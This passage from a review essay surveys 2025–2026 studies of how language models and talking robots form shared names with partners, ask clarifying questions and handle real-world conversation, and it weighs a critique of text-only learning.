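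*LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used photographs of baskets, which are harder to liken to other things. In each of four rounds, one partner described 12 baskets in order and the other arranged them in that order, with the partners keeping the same roles throughout. Pairs of people improved from 80% accuracy to more than 90%. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 points per round. The model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, and it introduced new wording for baskets that the pair had already identified.

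Attempts to repair misunderstandings also went badly. Some people asked GPT-5.2 to clarify and gave up when its answers did not help. When two copies of the model played together, one sometimes answered the other's question sensibly, but the copy that had asked still picked the wrong basket. People rated GPT-5.2 below 3 out of 5 on every question about working together.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the model showed no sign of building common ground. But they had switched off its reasoning so that it would reply quickly, which may explain part of the result. With reasoning off, accuracy between two copies of the model fell from 92% to 77% over the four rounds. With reasoning on, it was 92% to 100% in the last round, although the team ran each setting only once or twice. The model was still long-winded in all these versions.

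A follow-up, *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Paige and colleagues, 2026), compared two sets of instructions for pairs of GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 copies playing five rounds with the baskets. When instructed only to be informative but concise, GPT-5.5 pairs used about 710 words per round. When instructed to keep track of their descriptions and shorten them, they used 76% fewer. By the last round, they needed fewer than three words per basket, such as "rect picnic", and accuracy was 97.5%. The two sets of instructions also differed in other ways, including answer format, so the instruction to shorten descriptions may not explain the whole difference.

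GPT-5.5 can therefore use short names, but it did not infer on its own that they would be useful. Every extra word takes people time and effort, so they have a reason to be brief that a model lacks.

### Names that belong to one pair

Two partners may use the same words without having agreed on them, simply because those words are the obvious choice. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* by creating false pairs from records of tangram games, matching a round from one pair with another pair's round about the same figure at a similar point in the game. If shared wording depends on a shared history, the false pairs should have less shared wording than the real ones.

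Among people, the odds that a turn contained wording shared by both partners were almost seven times higher in real pairs than in false ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both kinds of pair.

The second figure is weak evidence because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Almost any two turns that long would share some wording, so the test had little chance of detecting a private agreement. The length of the descriptions is better evidence. By late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while GPT-5 used about 90%. GPT-5 also succeeded in 96% of its early rounds, so shared history could help it less than in Jones and colleagues' experiment, where its success rate started at 56%.

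Training can give a model a reason to be brief. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, had Google's Gemma 3 play against a simulated listener:

1. The speaker sees four pictures and the record of earlier turns, and writes four different descriptions of the target.
2. The listener guesses a picture from each description.
3. The shortest description that led to the right picture becomes the preferred one. Training makes the speaker more likely to produce it than any description that was longer or that failed.

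The team then tested the model with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter and success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, they became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this model than to the comparison versions. Training had to reward both success and brevity. A model rewarded only for success wrote messages that grew 7% longer during the game, and one rewarded only for brevity was often misunderstood.

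This is good evidence that the long-windedness comes from a lack of interaction rather than the lack of a body. The training added a partner who could misunderstand and a penalty for each word, but no new senses or movements. Only the speaker learned, which may have kept the two models from developing a private code. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) found that training on conversations between people also made models better at forming conventions, even though they had not been trained on this kind of game.

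### Asking or guessing

Another way to avoid misunderstandings is to ask clarifying questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises several tests in which language models asked too few. In one, ten models tended to answer without asking for clarification, and this tendency grew as the conversation went on. In another, models that used software tools often invented a missing detail instead of asking the user for it.

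Asking more clarifying questions can reduce a model's wrong assumptions without making its answers more accurate. *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026) compares strategies for handling ambiguous requests, using a simulated user. On one set of questions, models without a special strategy made an average of 0.81 wrong assumptions per conversation and got 63.5% of the answers right. Always asking for clarification cut wrong assumptions to 0.28, but accuracy fell to 59.8%, conversations became more than twice as long, and many of the extra questions were repetitive or irrelevant. A method called DisPO did slightly better than no strategy, with 0.68 wrong assumptions and 64.7% correct answers.

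A model therefore has to learn which questions are worth asking. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a company's tax-loss figure when the table has one for 2018 and another for 2019. The proposed training rewards a question according to how much the user's reply helps:

reward = log p(right answer with the reply) − log p(right answer without it)

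Here p is the probability that a separate, fixed model gives to the right answer. If asking "Which year?" raises p from 0.25 to 0.75, the reward is log 3, or about 1.1. If the reply doesn't change p, the reward is zero. A second part of the training teaches the model when to ask. As in a language game, a question is rewarded for what it achieves between two partners, and the method needs no camera or robot.

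### Robots that talk through a language model

A robot with a language model can talk about absent things from the start, which no agent in a language game has done. It also handles indirect requests well. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026), a robot carried out 84 of 90 spoken requests correctly, compared with 44 for a system that matched keywords. The language model interpreted "I'm thirsty" as a request for a drink, while the keyword system never did. Its six errors came from ambiguous phrasing. But the trials used only nine different instructions, ten times each, so they provide little evidence about open-ended dialogue.

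*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) tested recent models in a much wider range of situations. Each model controlled a simulated household robot over six simulated weeks with different residents. The robot could speak, search rooms and fetch things. Another language model chose or wrote the residents' reactions, which were partly scripted. GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5% of 750 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0%, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, passed 24.3%.

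The table gives average results for the best model from each of six developers.

| What the robot had to do | Episodes passed (%) |
|---|---|
| Handle indirect meaning, ambiguous instructions or a changed request | about 88 |
| Remember a person's preferences and history | 87 |
| Keep track of what each person knows or believes | 66 |

Kim and colleagues call adjusting to a changed request "repair", but this is easier than repairing a misunderstanding, because a person who says "Stop, leave the cup there" has already told the robot what is wrong. The weakest result in the table is for a skill closer to what a conversation partner needs. Suppose one resident had a rotten apple thrown away while another was out. If the second resident later asks for the apple, the robot should explain that it is gone. The robot may remember what happened to the apple and still fail to consider that this resident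 does not know.

All the models did worst in the episodes designed around several people with different wishes. GPT-6 Astra passed 77% of these. Extra training on social situations, most of them simulated, raised a smaller model's overall score from 27% to 53%. The model improved mostly by carrying out actions more reliably, and it improved least in the episodes with several people.

The software around a model also strongly affects its performance. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 46% of the household episodes with a minimal connection to the robot and almost 80% with better tools, memory and instructions. With the minimal connection, it often wrote a reply as text without using the command that makes the robot speak. Kim and colleagues also told the models who was speaking, which a real robot has to work out.

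One of the main problems for RoboCafé, a talking coffee robot at Johns Hopkins University, was keeping track of who was talking to it and which order they were talking about. Pineda, Kushwaha and colleagues (*RoboCafé in the Open*, 2026) ran the robot for 12 days, during which it took 148 orders. It made the coffee, chatted through GPT-4o-mini and kept summaries of earlier visits. It assumed that each conversation was with the person who had placed the order, but customers brought friends, passers-by joined in and one order followed another. Pineda and colleagues concluded that such a robot has to establish who is present, whose history applies, when a conversation begins and ends, and whether its record matches what is physically happening.

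These failures show that a robot talking with people in a real place, such as a corridor, has to work out who its partner is and when the conversation is over. In a language game, the script determines both. The failures do not show that a better language model would have helped, since the system could not tell who was speaking and its designers had chosen, for privacy reasons, not to recognise faces.

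Other robots have had trouble with timing:

- In *Conversations with Andrea* (2025), a museum android that used ChatGPT typically needed 5.4 seconds before its first word. Generating its mouth movements took longer than any other step.
- In *Fast Multi-Party Open-Ended Conversation with a Social Robot* (2025), delays averaged 1.35 seconds, but people still talked over the robot, and groups caused more recognition errors than single partners.
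- In *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation in a Real-World Dialogue Robot* (2026), a guide robot in a Japanese shopping mall tried to fill the pause with a short opening remark that fitted what the visitor seemed to want.

A body can even add new ways to fail. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) includes a first-hand account of a robot that gestured while it talked. The robot hit a visitor who was standing close to use its tablet, and kept talking. What happened to its arms had no effect on what it said, so it lacked the physical coupling that Steels wanted.

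### Four weaknesses blamed on text

Beuls and Van Eecke trace four weaknesses of language models to learning from text: the models produce fabricated information, reason poorly about what people mean, need enormous amounts of data, and pick up people's biases. They argue that the models lack both experience of the world and conversations with a purpose. Fixing one of these gaps may not help with the other. Beuls and Van Eecke also accept that their argument weakens as models learn from images and human feedback, which the leading models of 2026 do.

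Language models still make things up, or *hallucinate*. One explanation is that a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, whereas an agent in a language game speaks because of something it has perceived. But perception alone evidently does not prevent such errors, since GPT-5.2 sometimes described the wrong basket even though it had a picture of the right one. The agents in language games also have little opportunity to make things up, because they can talk only about what is in front of them.

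Beuls and Van Eecke considered logical reasoning notoriously difficult for language models, along with inferring what a speaker implies. For example, a colleague who mentions that the laboratory door was locked this morning implies that it is usually unlocked. Their claim now holds only in part. In Kelly and colleagues' tests, recent models did best at mathematics and step-by-step procedures, and in the simulated households they handled most indirect requests correctly. The models are still weaker at keeping track of what a listener knows and at adapting what they say. Vaduguru and colleagues' results suggest that practice with a partner can correct at least some of this.

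Nobody disputes that large language models need a lot of data. Beuls and Van Eecke report that GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens and a later model, Chinchilla, on 1.4 trillion, while a child hears an estimated 60 million by the age of five. They add that the comparison means very little because a child's input is so different. Language game experiments have not yet shown that interaction reduces the need for data. In the experiment with rendered objects, each agent took part in about 200,000 games and eventually used about 50 words, although it was already communicating fairly well after 10,000 games. Making better use of the training material can also reduce the need for data without interaction, as in Lee and Hwang's selective training with pictures.

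Interaction may even make biases worse. In the naming games between language models, a small bias in the model could determine which word a whole population adopted. Beuls and Van Eecke expect biases to be easier to correct in agents that learn from games, because nobody can check all the text that a language model trains on. That is plausible for a world of coloured solids. But a robot that learned from conversations with millions of owners would hear the same prejudices about age, religion and sex that people write down, and its designers could not check every conversation either.
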